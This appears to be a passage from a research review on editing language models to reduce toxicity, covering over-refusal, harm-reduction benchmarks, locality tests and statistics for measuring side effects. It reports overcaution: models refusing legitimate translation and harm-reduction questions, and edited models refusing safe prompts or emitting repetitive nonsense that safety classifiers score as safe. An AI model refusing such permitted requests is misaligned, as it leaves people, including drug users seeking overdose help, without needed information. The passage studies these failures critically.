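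Over-refusal differs from ordinary refusal in more than strength. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied cases in which Llama 3.1 8B refused a legitimate task because of the text involved, such as translating a sentence about making a poisonous gas. They compared the average direction of these mistaken refusals with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. The cosine similarity leveled off at about 0.41, so only about 17% of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

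The over-refusal direction also varied from task to task. When the model wrongly refused a translation request, its activations resembled those for other translation requests more than those for harmful requests. A single general adjustment for over-refusal may therefore fail on some kinds, and harm-reduction advice could need its own, though this is an inference because none of the tasks involved such advice. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that superficial differences between them may explain why a probe could tell the two kinds of refusal apart even in the earliest layers.

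The two studies are compatible. Steering a model strongly towards refusal makes it refuse almost everything, but an unsteered model's mistaken refusals can still have more specific causes.

### A more selective refusal edit

The best evidence that an edit can add refusals selectively comes from Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Their method sets selected rows of a model's weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. To choose the rows, they used 64 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, and estimated how strongly each row pushed the model to begin with words like "Sure" instead of "Unfortunately". A row's score is

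$$S_i=\big(c_i^{\text{harmful}}-c_i^{\text{harmless}}\big)-\lambda\,m_i.$$

Here $c_i$ ranks how much row $i$ encourages compliance with each kind of prompt, $m_i$ ranks its importance for predicting Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects that ability. The rows with the highest scores encourage compliance mainly with harmful requests and matter little for ordinary text.

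In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 1–2% of the rows raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer had much less effect, so the choice of rows mattered. Perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but this is less impressive because Eswar and colleagues selected settings that kept that rate to 10% or less.

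The result was very different on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder test of 1,000 safe prompts that look harmful, including provocatively phrased chemistry questions. Llama refused about 30% of them before editing and between 57% and 88% afterwards. Accuracy on school-level mathematics also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the edits for hate and crime.

The medical edits, which are the closest to harm reduction, were among the worst. Refusal of medical requests depended on so many rows that the researchers had to remove about 10% of them. The edited model then solved almost no mathematics problems, and its score on MMLU dropped by about 45 points. Edits for legal requests failed in the same way. Eswar and colleagues present the edited models as research tools and say that a production edit would be milder.

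These results show that an edit can spare harmless prompts like the ones used to design it. Questions about overdoses are probably more like the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, although including them among the matched pairs might improve the result.

### How models answer harm-reduction questions

No known study has tested a model on harm-reduction questions before and after an internal edit. The available evidence comes from unedited models.

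The largest test is *HRIPBench*, in which Wang and colleagues (a different team from DINM's) put 2,160 questions to 11 models from 2025 or earlier. Most were yes-or-no questions about safety, and the rest were about quantities, such as doses and durations, or the risk of combining two drugs. The team used GPT-4o-mini to extract most of the questions and reference answers from harm-reduction resources.

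Outright refusal was rare. Ten of the 11 models gave a valid response to at least 95% of the questions. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, with 88.5%, mainly because it returned empty text for most questions about quantities. Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek R1 model answered more than 97%, although models from the same two families refused to explain the wheel filter to Choo and colleagues. This may be because Choo and colleagues asked how to do something, whereas most of *HRIPBench* asks whether something is safe. The *HRIPBench* instructions for the yes-or-no questions may also have discouraged refusals, because they mentioned harm reduction and required an answer that began with "yes" or "no".

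A model can also be unhelpful without refusing. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, answered every yes-or-no question, so an evaluation that counted only refusals would give it a perfect score. But it nearly always said "no", meaning "not safe", and found only 15% of the cases in which the correct answer was "yes". GPT-4.1 found 78% of them, and 96% of its "yes" answers were correct, so most of its mistakes were also wrong "no" answers.

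Wang and colleagues attribute OpenBio's behavior to embedded moderation, which is plausible, but they didn't compare OpenBio with a version that lacks it. They also warn that guardrails may reflect a prohibitionist view of drugs and censor vital information, citing Gomes and Sultan's research on social media moderation. Moderating posts differs from training a model, so that research supports the concern but doesn't show that it applies to edits.

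Refusals could matter a great deal to the people asking. Wang, who led the *HRIPBench* research, notes in *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* that stigma and criminalization drive people who use drugs away from formal care and towards online communities, where a delayed reply can be fatal.

### Answers that are worse than refusals

A model that answers every question isn't necessarily safer. In *HRIPBench*, models' accuracy on quantities was often below 60%, even when the researchers allowed some error. Models usually overestimated the risk of combining drugs, but o4-mini described taking opioids with ketamine as low risk under medical supervision. The reference source calls the combination dangerous because someone who passes out could choke on vomit. *Lived Experience Not Found* (2024) reports that models struggled to match experts on the side effects of psychiatric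 medication.

Tone can make such errors harder to notice. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, one expert warns that answers can sound compassionate and clinically informed yet contain critical mistakes. The article also describes Sam Nelson, whose tone ChatGPT mirrored over many hours while he was intoxicated or planning to be. If a model would have given a wrong dose, an edit that makes it refuse could prevent harm.

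Giving models better information is an alternative to having them refuse. When Wang and colleagues gave the 11 models passages from harm-reduction resources, nine answered yes-or-no questions more accurately, and the most serious underestimates of combined risks disappeared. However, milder underestimates became more common, and Qwen 3 32B gave valid responses to only 59% of questions, down from 96%. The Australian Alcohol and Drug Foundation took a similar approach with its chatbot dib, which draws only on the foundation's own website, according to TalkingDrugs' *Is there a place for AI in harm reduction*. Drug clinicians and people with experience of drug use tested it extensively.

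Specialists may also disagree about what a model should say. *ClinAlign* (2026) trains medical models on clinicians' preferences. Its guidance on substance use recommends highlighting the warning signs of overdose and withdrawal but avoiding "actionable details that facilitate misuse". *Lived Experience Not Found* instead judges harm-reduction advice by whether it is practical, relevant, specific and clear, with explicit steps.

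Both standards would favor a full answer to the question about the friend and the heroin. They could conflict over the wheel filter, because the steps that make an injection less dangerous are also details about injecting. An engineer collecting examples for a refusal edit would have to choose between the two standards.

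## How locality is tested now

Researchers first developed locality tests for factual edits, where it is fairly clear what should change and what shouldn't. The tests used for toxicity edits leave out the most useful part of that work, checking the text closest to the target.

### Testing an edited fact

Researchers usually score a factual edit in three ways. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer, generalization is how often it still does so when the question is reworded, and specificity is how well it keeps its answers to questions the edit shouldn't affect. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, scored 99.6% for efficacy, 95.1% for generalization and 70.1% for specificity on GPT-2 XL. The unedited model scored 78.7% for specificity, so the edits had damaged the model's recall of some unrelated facts.

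Many of these scores come from CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements that researchers insert into a model one by one. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To test specificity, CounterFact supplies "neighborhood prompts" about other subjects for which the old answer is correct. Montesquieu also spoke French, so one of the prompts is "The native language of Montesquieu is". If $\mathcal N$ is the set of neighborhood prompts, $o^c$ the correct answer ("French") and $o^*$ the inserted one ("English"), the neighborhood score is

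$$\text{NS}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal N}\mathbf 1\big[P^*(o^c\mid x)>P^*(o^*\mid x)\big].$$

Here $P^*$ is a probability under the edited model, and the bracket is 1 when the model still gives the correct answer the higher probability and 0 otherwise.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed that CounterFact's locality test was too easy. The researchers used ROME, which edits the weights of a single MLP layer, to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 Medium. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also gave Rome as Obama's birthplace. CounterFact couldn't detect this because its neighborhood prompts never mention the subject of the edit.

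Their harder version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French. These are the neighborhood scores for GPT-J:

| Edit | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
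| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because models tend to repeat a word that has just appeared in the prompt. Edited models should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same test. On CounterFact, MEMIT lowered the score by one percentage point and looked like the most precise method. On CounterFact+, MEMIT lowered it by 23 points, ROME by 30 and fine-tuning by only 9. But fine-tuning is worse at generalizing to paraphrases, so part of its precision may come from making a weaker edit.

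The neighborhood score has another weakness, because it compares only two words. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome can also make "Vatican" more likely, and the score would miss it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before the edit ($P$) and after it ($P^*$), over every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

$$\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

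Putting the edited statement in front of the prompt increased this divergence about 11-fold for MEMIT, five-fold for ROME and 1.6-fold for fine-tuning.

Even CounterFact+ covers only the neighbors that someone has written down. Liu and colleagues tried to get around this by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt as it enters the model. They compared the model's final activations on the noisy prompt before and after the edit, on a scale where 100 means they point in the same direction. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 67.7 and ROME scored 54.1. The test needs no correct answers, which would make it convenient for toxicity edits, but random noise is unlikely to turn a sentence into African American English (AAE) or an insult into a greeting.

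### Why toxicity is harder to test

The neighbors of a factual edit are easy to list because anyone can look up, for example, who else spoke French, and nobody disputes that Montesquieu did. The harmless neighbors of a toxic text are harder to identify. They include friendly posts with reclaimed slurs, and the annotators of IYKYK often disagreed about whether such a post was derogatory. Whoever writes the test must decide that first, and the decision can determine whether an edit passes.

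Most harmless text also has no single correct continuation. A factual prompt can have one right answer, such as "French" rather than "English", but a story in AAE can go on in thousands of good ways. The divergence avoids this problem because it only compares the edited model with the original. But it counts every change as damage, including the changes an edit should make. Before detoxification, GPT-2 continued some fairly harmless prompts with crude remarks, and a successful edit has to change its predictions on those prompts.

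The most important difference is which texts researchers check. CounterFact's neighbors are deliberately close to the edit, because that is where a careless edit does damage. Suau and colleagues instead measured AurA's effect on perplexity only at the two extremes, on Wikipedia and on six categories of toxic Jigsaw comments. Perplexity on the toxic comments rose by a median of 193. An equivalent test of the Darrieux edit would check that the model now says "English" and can still define photosynthesis, but would not include any other French speaker.

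### What researchers check after a toxicity edit

The table lists the main side-effect tests for seven toxicity edits and the closest any of those tests came to covering dialect, identity mentions, reclaimed slurs or harm-reduction content.

| Edit | Main tests of side effects | Closest to the four kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| AurA | Wikipedia perplexity, five common-sense and question-answering tasks, human ratings of coherence | Perplexity on "identity hate" comments, where a rise counted as success |
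| ProFS | Wikipedia perplexity, seven general tests | None |
| EigenShift | Wikipedia perplexity | None |
| DINM | General abilities, such as trivia questions | None |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | Fluency ratings by GPT-4o-mini, seven general benchmarks | Questions about the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful |
| GAPS | Wikipedia perplexity, MMLU | None |
| CausalDetox | Perplexity, fluency ratings by GPT-4o-mini and by people, school-level mathematics | Sentences adapted from ToxiGen, used to provoke toxicity |

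None of these tests gives a separate result for any of the four kinds of harmless text. Wikipedia contains ordinary identity mentions, but an average over all its text can hide damage to them. In CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues used their version of ToxiGen, which looks relevant to this kind of damage, to test whether the model became less toxic. They did not use it to test whether the model could still write normally about minority groups.

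"Perplexity" can also refer to different tests. For AurA, it measures how well the *edited* model predicts Wikipedia. For CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues describe using the *base* model to calculate the perplexity of the edited model's output, as a check on fluency. A model could pass the second test by writing fluent standard English even if it had become much worse at reading AAE.

Some researchers also use side-effect tests to set the strength of the edit. Fereidouni and colleagues did this for GAPS, with the same limits as in the DSAS experiment. On Gemma 3 4B, DSAS with GAPS had an MMLU score of 0.569, just above the minimum of 0.568. On Qwen 3 1.7B, the same combination had a perplexity of 14.07, just below the maximum of 14.10. This is a sensible way to compare methods at the same level of measured side effects, but it pushes each edit about as far as the chosen tests allow. The strength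 can keep rising even if the edit damages the model's performance on text that neither test contains.

Perplexity and MMLU don't always agree either. When Fereidouni and colleagues used GAPS to stop models from writing about concepts such as football or churches, perplexity improved on Gemma but MMLU scores barely changed. On Qwen, the improvement was mostly in MMLU. If two tests of general ability can rank edits differently, neither is likely to be a good substitute for a test on dialect.

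### Safe answers that are nonsense

An edit can also score too well on a test because broken output counts as safe, a problem called pseudo-detoxification. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tries to trick a model into explaining how to hack a cash machine. A good edit would make the model refuse, but some edited models produced something like "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier accepts.

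DINM trains one layer of a model to refuse an attack. In a test on six models with 50 attacks from SafeEdit, unsafe answers nearly disappeared, but most of the models showed severe repetition. Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B produced almost nothing but repeated text. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. On a different set of 100 attacks, Qwen2's unsafe answers fell from 84 to 7 according to the classifier, and from 88 to 3 according to human annotators. DINM can therefore work as intended, but a high safety score doesn't show that it has, because a model that only repeats itself also gives few unsafe answers.

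Dong and colleagues varied the strength of the edit by trying five learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and up to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally gave fewer unsafe answers but more repetition, while the weakest edits left many unsafe answers however long the training went on. They therefore started counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, and chose the settings for each model that minimized the total. Their detector flags only extreme repetition, so it would miss fluent nonsense.

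Settings that worked for a single attack often failed when the researchers made as many as ten edits to the same model. Failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. Even Qwen2 got worse after more than eight edits. A developer would presumably want to block far more than ten attacks, so single-edit results are a poor guide to how a finished product would behave.

CausalDetox shows a similar trade-off with steering. Steering five attention heads reduced Mistral 7B's toxicity score from 0.310 to 0.248, and GPT-4o-mini rated the output's fluency 1.70 out of 2. Steering 18 heads at the same strength reduced toxicity to 0.046, but fluency fell to 0.30. Wang and colleagues reported both results and chose the milder setting. Perplexity rose from 10.5 to 71.8 in this failure, but it might not rise for a loop like "Car. Car. Car.", because repetitive text is easy to predict.

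Strictly speaking, nonsense in reply to an attack is a failure of efficacy, because the edit is meant to change how the model responds to attacks. But tests on harmless text can miss nonsense too. If someone asks how to recognize an overdose and the model replies by repeating the same text over and over, a test that only counts refusals will record the reply as an answer.

### Steering compared with prompting

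Most papers compare a new edit with other edits, but a developer could also tell the model how to behave. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in SteerScope, an evaluation of 23 methods on 15 metrics. The researchers tested how well each method made Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B express a given concept in their answers. Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, including lower fluency, worse mathematics, more social bias and more refusals of harmless requests. The researchers averaged these eleven into one score, where 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

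No activation steering method made either model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects. A language model wrote the prompts by turning each concept into a short instruction. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with average side effects of 0.12. Trained interventions generally did better than directions taken straight from the activations, such as the difference of means.

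The researchers also built the interventions in English and then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for three of the methods on Gemma 2 2B. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, and each change is relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Language | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
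| Prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting | Other four | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR | Other four | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Difference of means | Other four | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Steering with the difference of means had the same intended effect in the other languages as in English, but more than twice the side effects. A researcher who tested it only in English would have underestimated the side effects in the other languages. Yang and colleagues didn't test any dialect, and the gap could be much smaller for AAE, which is far closer to standard English than Korean is. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that side effects measured on one kind of text will be the same on another.

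SteerScope tested adding a concept to a model's answers, whereas toxicity edits try to remove something, so its results don't show that prompting is the better way to reduce toxicity. Suau and colleagues compared the two approaches on toxicity in the chat model Falcon-7B-instruct. Instructions to be polite reduced toxicity only 1.28-fold on average, while AurA combined with the same instructions reduced it 2.35-fold. When the instructions told the model to be toxic, AurA still halved its toxicity on average. Falcon dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions better, so prompting may now work as well as editing. But it is still easier for a user to talk a model out of an instruction than out of a change to its weights.

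### Bias scores and willingness to answer

Researchers sometimes use a bias benchmark to check whether an edit has made a model treat particular groups worse. A common choice is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions such as which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. Each question has an ambiguous version, where the text doesn't give the answer and the correct choice is "unknown", and a version where the text makes the answer clear.

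Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the score for ambiguous questions combines two different things. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the model names one of the people, and $p$ the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. The score is then

$$s=a\,(2p-1).$$

If a model names someone 90% of the time and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype, it scores 0.36. If steering makes it name someone only 45% of the time, the score halves to 0.18, even though 70% of the answers that name someone still fit the stereotype. Answering "unknown" more often is an improvement on the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, but an error on the others.

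Li and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B away from stereotyped answers and tested it on BBQ, a bias benchmark. The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. The bias score on clear questions, which is calculated without "unknown" answers, fell in only eight categories, and the average drop was one-seventh as large. In a test on 1,500 clear questions, steering changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown", which is always wrong for these questions.

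In the religion category, the combined score barely changed, falling from 0.075 to 0.072, because two changes offset each other. The model named someone on 49% of the ambiguous questions, down from 85%, but those answers became more stereotyped. Dividing each score by the matching share gives $2p-1$, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

This doesn't happen with every edit. Across 99 combinations of settings, the change in willingness to answer explained more than half of the change in stereotyped answers in 17% of cases, and all of it in 11%. Steering Llama 3.2 3B barely affected how often it answered, but the score on the clear questions fell in all six categories tested, which suggests a real change in preference. A developer can't tell from a method's description which of these will happen, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting how often the model answers next to every bias score.

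SteerScope includes the ambiguous BBQ score among its measures of side effects, so a method that makes a model say "unknown" more often can appear to reduce bias. Toxicity scores could have a similar problem, though Li and colleagues studied only bias. If an edited model refuses to continue tweets in AAE, its measured toxicity on AAE will fall because it produces no toxic continuations.

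## A better test of locality for toxicity edits

Researchers could test toxicity edits much better than they do now, mostly with existing data and methods. The test proposed here measures how much more an edit harms a model's performance on each kind of harmless text than on a closely matched reference text, and it compares edits that remove the same amount of toxicity. Its parts come from published studies, but nobody has tried combining them.

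### Choosing the texts

Before seeing any results, an engineer should write down what the edit is meant to change. Otherwise, almost any damage can later pass as intended. "Less toxicity" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the model may still swear in a story or quote an insult for a moderator. A clearer target would be fewer insults and threats against a person or group, with everything else unchanged.

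The next step is to collect harmless texts of all four kinds and pair each one with a reference text that differs as little as possible. These pairs are suggestions:

| Kind of text | Harmless text | Reference text | Weakness of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | A friendly tweet in African American English (AAE) | The same tweet in Standard American English | The translation may be more polite |
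| Identity mention | "I am a gay man" | "I am a married man" | The two words differ in more than how often people attack the group |
| Reclaimed slur | A greeting between friends that includes the slur | The same greeting with "friends" instead | The greeting loses some of its meaning |
| Harm reduction | "How can I tell if my friend has overdosed on heroin?" | The same question about insulin | The correct answers differ |

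Each text should appear a second time after a toxic message, as if the user had received the message and wanted help replying. Factual edits did much more damage when CounterFact+ put the edited statement before the prompt, and a toxic message might similarly expose damage from a toxicity edit.

### A model for the dialect pairs

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, an audit from July 2026, is the best example to follow for the dialect pairs. It didn't test a toxicity edit, but the researchers had to work out how to change a text's dialect without changing its meaning, as any such test would require.

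They started with 17,495 tweets of at least ten words from a collection by likely AAE speakers. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English, then translated the result back into AAE. After removing a few failures, they released 17,479 triplets of original tweet, standard version and back-translation as REAL-AAE.

The back-translation helps to separate a model's dialect bias from the translator's mistakes. The researchers asked six models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, to label the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral. They then calculated conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI):

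$$\text{cDGI}=P\big(y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{standard}}\,\big|\,y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{back}}\big).$$

Here each $y$ is the label the model gave to one version. If the translator changed a tweet's meaning, the back-translation will probably keep the change, and the model will label it differently from the original. The condition removes such tweets, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to come from dialect. The measure also excludes back-translations that native AAE speakers didn't find natural.

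A score of 1 means that changing the dialect never changed the label. Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 0.87, and Llama 3.1 70B lowest, at 0.53. Without the condition, they scored 0.85 and 0.47, so translation errors explain only a small part of the disagreement. A model that labeled every tweet "neutral" would also score 1, so anyone using cDGI before and after an edit should also check the labels against human ones.

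Three native speakers checked 2,000 triplets. The paper's summary reports "91.3% semantic agreement", which is how often all three gave the same answer, not how often the translation kept the meaning. The translations may also have changed the tone. In one tweet, "bull ish bull ish n more bull ish" became "nonsense, nonsense, and more nonsense". A separate sentiment classifier rated 3,392 of the original tweets as positive, but 4,440 of the standard versions. Either the translator made the tweets more positive or the classifier misread AAE, and these counts don't show which.

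This matters more for toxicity than for sentiment, because an edit that made "bull ish" less likely might be suppressing AAE or just swearing. The native speakers could help distinguish the two, because they also marked tweets with wording that looks toxic but has a harmless meaning. A test of toxicity edits needs these tweets, but the paper doesn't report those answers.

### Which features of AAE models resist

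The researchers also split each tweet into a context and a continuation. If $s$ and $a$ are the standard and AAE contexts, and $S$ and $A$ the matching continuations, the preference for standard English is

$$\big[\log P(S\mid s)-\log P(A\mid s)\big]-\big[\log P(A\mid a)-\log P(S\mid a)\big].$$

Each bracket measures how strongly the model favors the continuation that matches the context. The difference is zero if the model matches both dialects equally well.

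All six models preferred standard English, most strongly in sentences with syntactic features such as negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". The score is summed over the whole continuation, so sentences that differ from standard English in more words may score higher for that reason alone. Still, the result is a good reason to label the features in each test sentence. An edit could preserve a model's handling of "finna" but damage its handling of "ain't nobody", and an average over all AAE would hide that.

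A multiple-choice version of the test was less reliable. Phi-4 picked the AAE continuation after an AAE context 40% of the time, but 60% when the researchers cut the tweets at a different point. They attribute the change to missing or repeated words where the two halves met, and treat the probability score as the main result.

The researchers then steered the models towards AAE by adding the dialect direction at the four layers that causal tracing had identified as mattering most to the preference. After an AAE context, the models now picked the AAE continuation 50% to 66% of the time, up from 30% to 44%, and their MMLU and mathematics scores hardly changed. In a blind comparison of 200 pairs of continuations, three native speakers on the research team judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%. The researchers had left out posts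 with slurs or explicit sexual terms because models often refuse or rewrite them, so the results don't cover some of the posts that a toxicity edit is most likely to affect.

The researchers warn that reversing the direction could increase the bias. A toxicity edit could accidentally increase it too if it pushed activations the same way.

### Measuring the extra damage

The central measure of the proposed test is the change in log perplexity for a group of texts $g$ minus the change for its reference texts $r$:

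$$D_g=\ln\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{edited}}(g)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}(g)}-\ln\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{edited}}(r)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}(r)}.$$

Comparing each text with itself before and after the edit controls for any weakness the model already had, which is why Welbl and colleagues measured loss this way. Subtracting the reference also controls for damage that the edit does to all similar text.

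Xu and colleagues' factors for PPLM, 4.3 on tweets with identity terms and 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English, give

$$D_g=\ln 4.3-\ln 2.1\approx1.46-0.74=0.72.$$

Since $e^{0.72}$ is about 2, the edit multiplied perplexity by about twice as much on the identity tweets. The tweets weren't matched pairs, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

Researchers should report both changes as well as the difference, because $D_g$ can look better when the model gets worse. At the strongest setting in the dialect-steering experiment, Phi-4's perplexity rose by 15% on AAE and 70% on standard English, which gives $D_g=\ln1.15-\ln1.70\approx-0.39$. The negative value looks like a gain for AAE even though the model became worse at predicting both dialects.

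Researchers testing these edits should also report the change in the log probability of the whole message. Perplexity is an average per token, and unusual spellings often break into more tokens. If a tweet has 15 tokens in AAE and 12 in standard English, the same drop in log probability per token adds up to a 25% larger drop for the AAE version.

### What else to measure

Perplexity alone can miss refusals and avoided topics. It also can't fairly compare an edit with a prompt, because a prompt changes the text that the model is conditioned on. Prompting needs to be in the comparison, since it did well in Yang and colleagues' SteerScope evaluation. The proposed test therefore adds three other measures:

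- For understanding, researchers ask questions about each text and its reference, such as what the writer means or feels, and check the answers for accuracy as well as agreement.
- For the quality of generated text, people who use the dialect or belong to the group compare continuations from before and after the edit, without knowing which is which.
- For refusal, researchers ask for help with each text and count refusals separately from irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

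Models that can reason before they answer should be tested with reasoning both on and off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to other questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and changed clearly only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Reasoning might also hide the side effects of a toxicity edit, although nobody has tested this.

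### Comparing edits fairly

An edit that barely reduces toxicity will usually do little damage. Researchers should therefore run each edit at several strengths and compare $D_g$ at the strengths that reduce toxicity equally, for example by half. Several strengths are needed because Xu and colleagues found that the gap between dialects widened as detoxification became stronger.

A random edit is a useful control because *any* disturbance to the model might harm its performance on AAE more than on standard English. If a random edit produces the same $D_g$ as the toxicity edit, the damage doesn't depend on what the toxicity edit targets. But a random edit generally can't reduce toxicity as much, so it has to match the toxicity edit in some other way.

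*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) matches edits by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts, measured with Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is better than giving the steering vectors the same length, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The controls include random directions and a steering direction recalculated after swapping the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs of examples.

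Both controls have weaknesses. Completely random directions are almost perpendicular to the real one, so they are easy to beat. In the main experiment, which steered a model away from telling users what they want to hear, a quarter of the directions from swapped labels had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, so using them as controls partly repeats the edit being tested. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities.

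They also tested a detoxification direction. Its intended effect was larger than that of all the controls in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B, and the DeepSeek-V2-Lite result was sensitive to a statistical assumption. An edit that appears to target toxicity in one model may therefore not do so in another.

The test also needs a control for where the edit is made. In the dialect-steering experiment, steering four random layers of Phi-4 reduced bias about two-thirds as much as steering the traced layers did. But it raised perplexity on AAE from 124 to 134, whereas steering the traced layers lowered it to 107.

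The test also needs checking. Kaplan checked it by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and by introducing changes of known size. For toxicity edits, researchers could build several versions of the same edit, each with more AAE in the toxic examples. If $D_g$ for AAE didn't rise with the amount of AAE added, the test wouldn't be sensitive enough.

### Scores for each group

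A gated edit gives every text a score, so researchers can also evaluate the gate as a classifier. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, introduced metrics for this that don't depend on a threshold. Three of them are AUROCs that compare different sets of texts:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless texts that both mention the group. A low value means the classifier can't tell them apart.
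- BPSN AUC compares toxic texts from the background, meaning the rest of the data, with harmless texts that mention the group. A low value points to false positives.
- BNSP AUC compares harmless background texts with toxic texts that mention the group. A low value points to missed toxicity.

Another measure is the average equality gap. For harmless texts, it is the probability that a text about the group scores higher than a background text, minus one half. Zero is ideal and 0.5 is the maximum.

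These are the results for "gay" in two versions of Perspective, on simple sentences built from templates:

| Metric | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equality gap, harmless texts | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Version 1 separated toxic and harmless sentences about gay people almost perfectly, but it scored a harmless one above a toxic background sentence 43% of the time. Version 6, trained with the balanced data that Dixon and colleagues proposed, did so 16% of the time. The equality gap barely changed, so a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. A gate with scores like these could work well at a high threshold but switch on for many harmless sentences at a low one. Researchers should therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold the edit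 uses.

Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in the template sentences, so a test needs real text too.

Researchers should report results for each group separately. In Kaplan's experiments, a single overall score would have missed a clear change that affected only some kinds of behavior. The worst group deserves special attention, but small samples make it look worse than it is. If a model refuses 5% of prompts from each of 20 groups and researchers test 100 prompts per group, the highest refusal rate they observe will be about 9% on average, by chance alone.

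*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the gap between groups have this upward bias and offers a corrected estimate. It also warns against dropping small groups, because that can exclude people who are already marginalized. A simple alternative is to identify the worst group with half of the prompts and measure its refusal rate with the other half.

### How many prompts?

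Suppose an edit raises refusals of harm-reduction questions from 5% to 10%. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide to clinical research, happens to use the same percentages in an example about repeat surgery on broken ankles. With $p_1=0.05$, $p_2=0.10$ and an average of $\bar p=0.075$, each of two independent groups needs

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx434$$

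prompts. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means that it would detect a real increase of this size four times out of five.

Chance and colleagues' IYKYK corpus has only 100 posts for each slur. With that many posts in each group, the study would have about 27% power, and refusals would have to rise from 5% to about 17% for it to reach 80%.

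Testing the same prompts before and after the edit can reduce the number needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If the edit only adds refusals, the difference is 1 for 5% of prompts and 0 for the rest, with a variance of $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. The number needed is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.0475}{0.05^2}\approx149.$$

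If the edit also makes the model answer some prompts it used to refuse, the number of prompts needed rises, reaching about 431 if refusals before and after the edit are unrelated. Comparing the change on these prompts with the change on reference texts adds noise and usually requires more prompts.

Paraphrases of one question count as a single prompt, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent made the error bars a third as wide as they should have been.

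A study that finds no increase should report how large an increase it could have missed. If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, its true refusal rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

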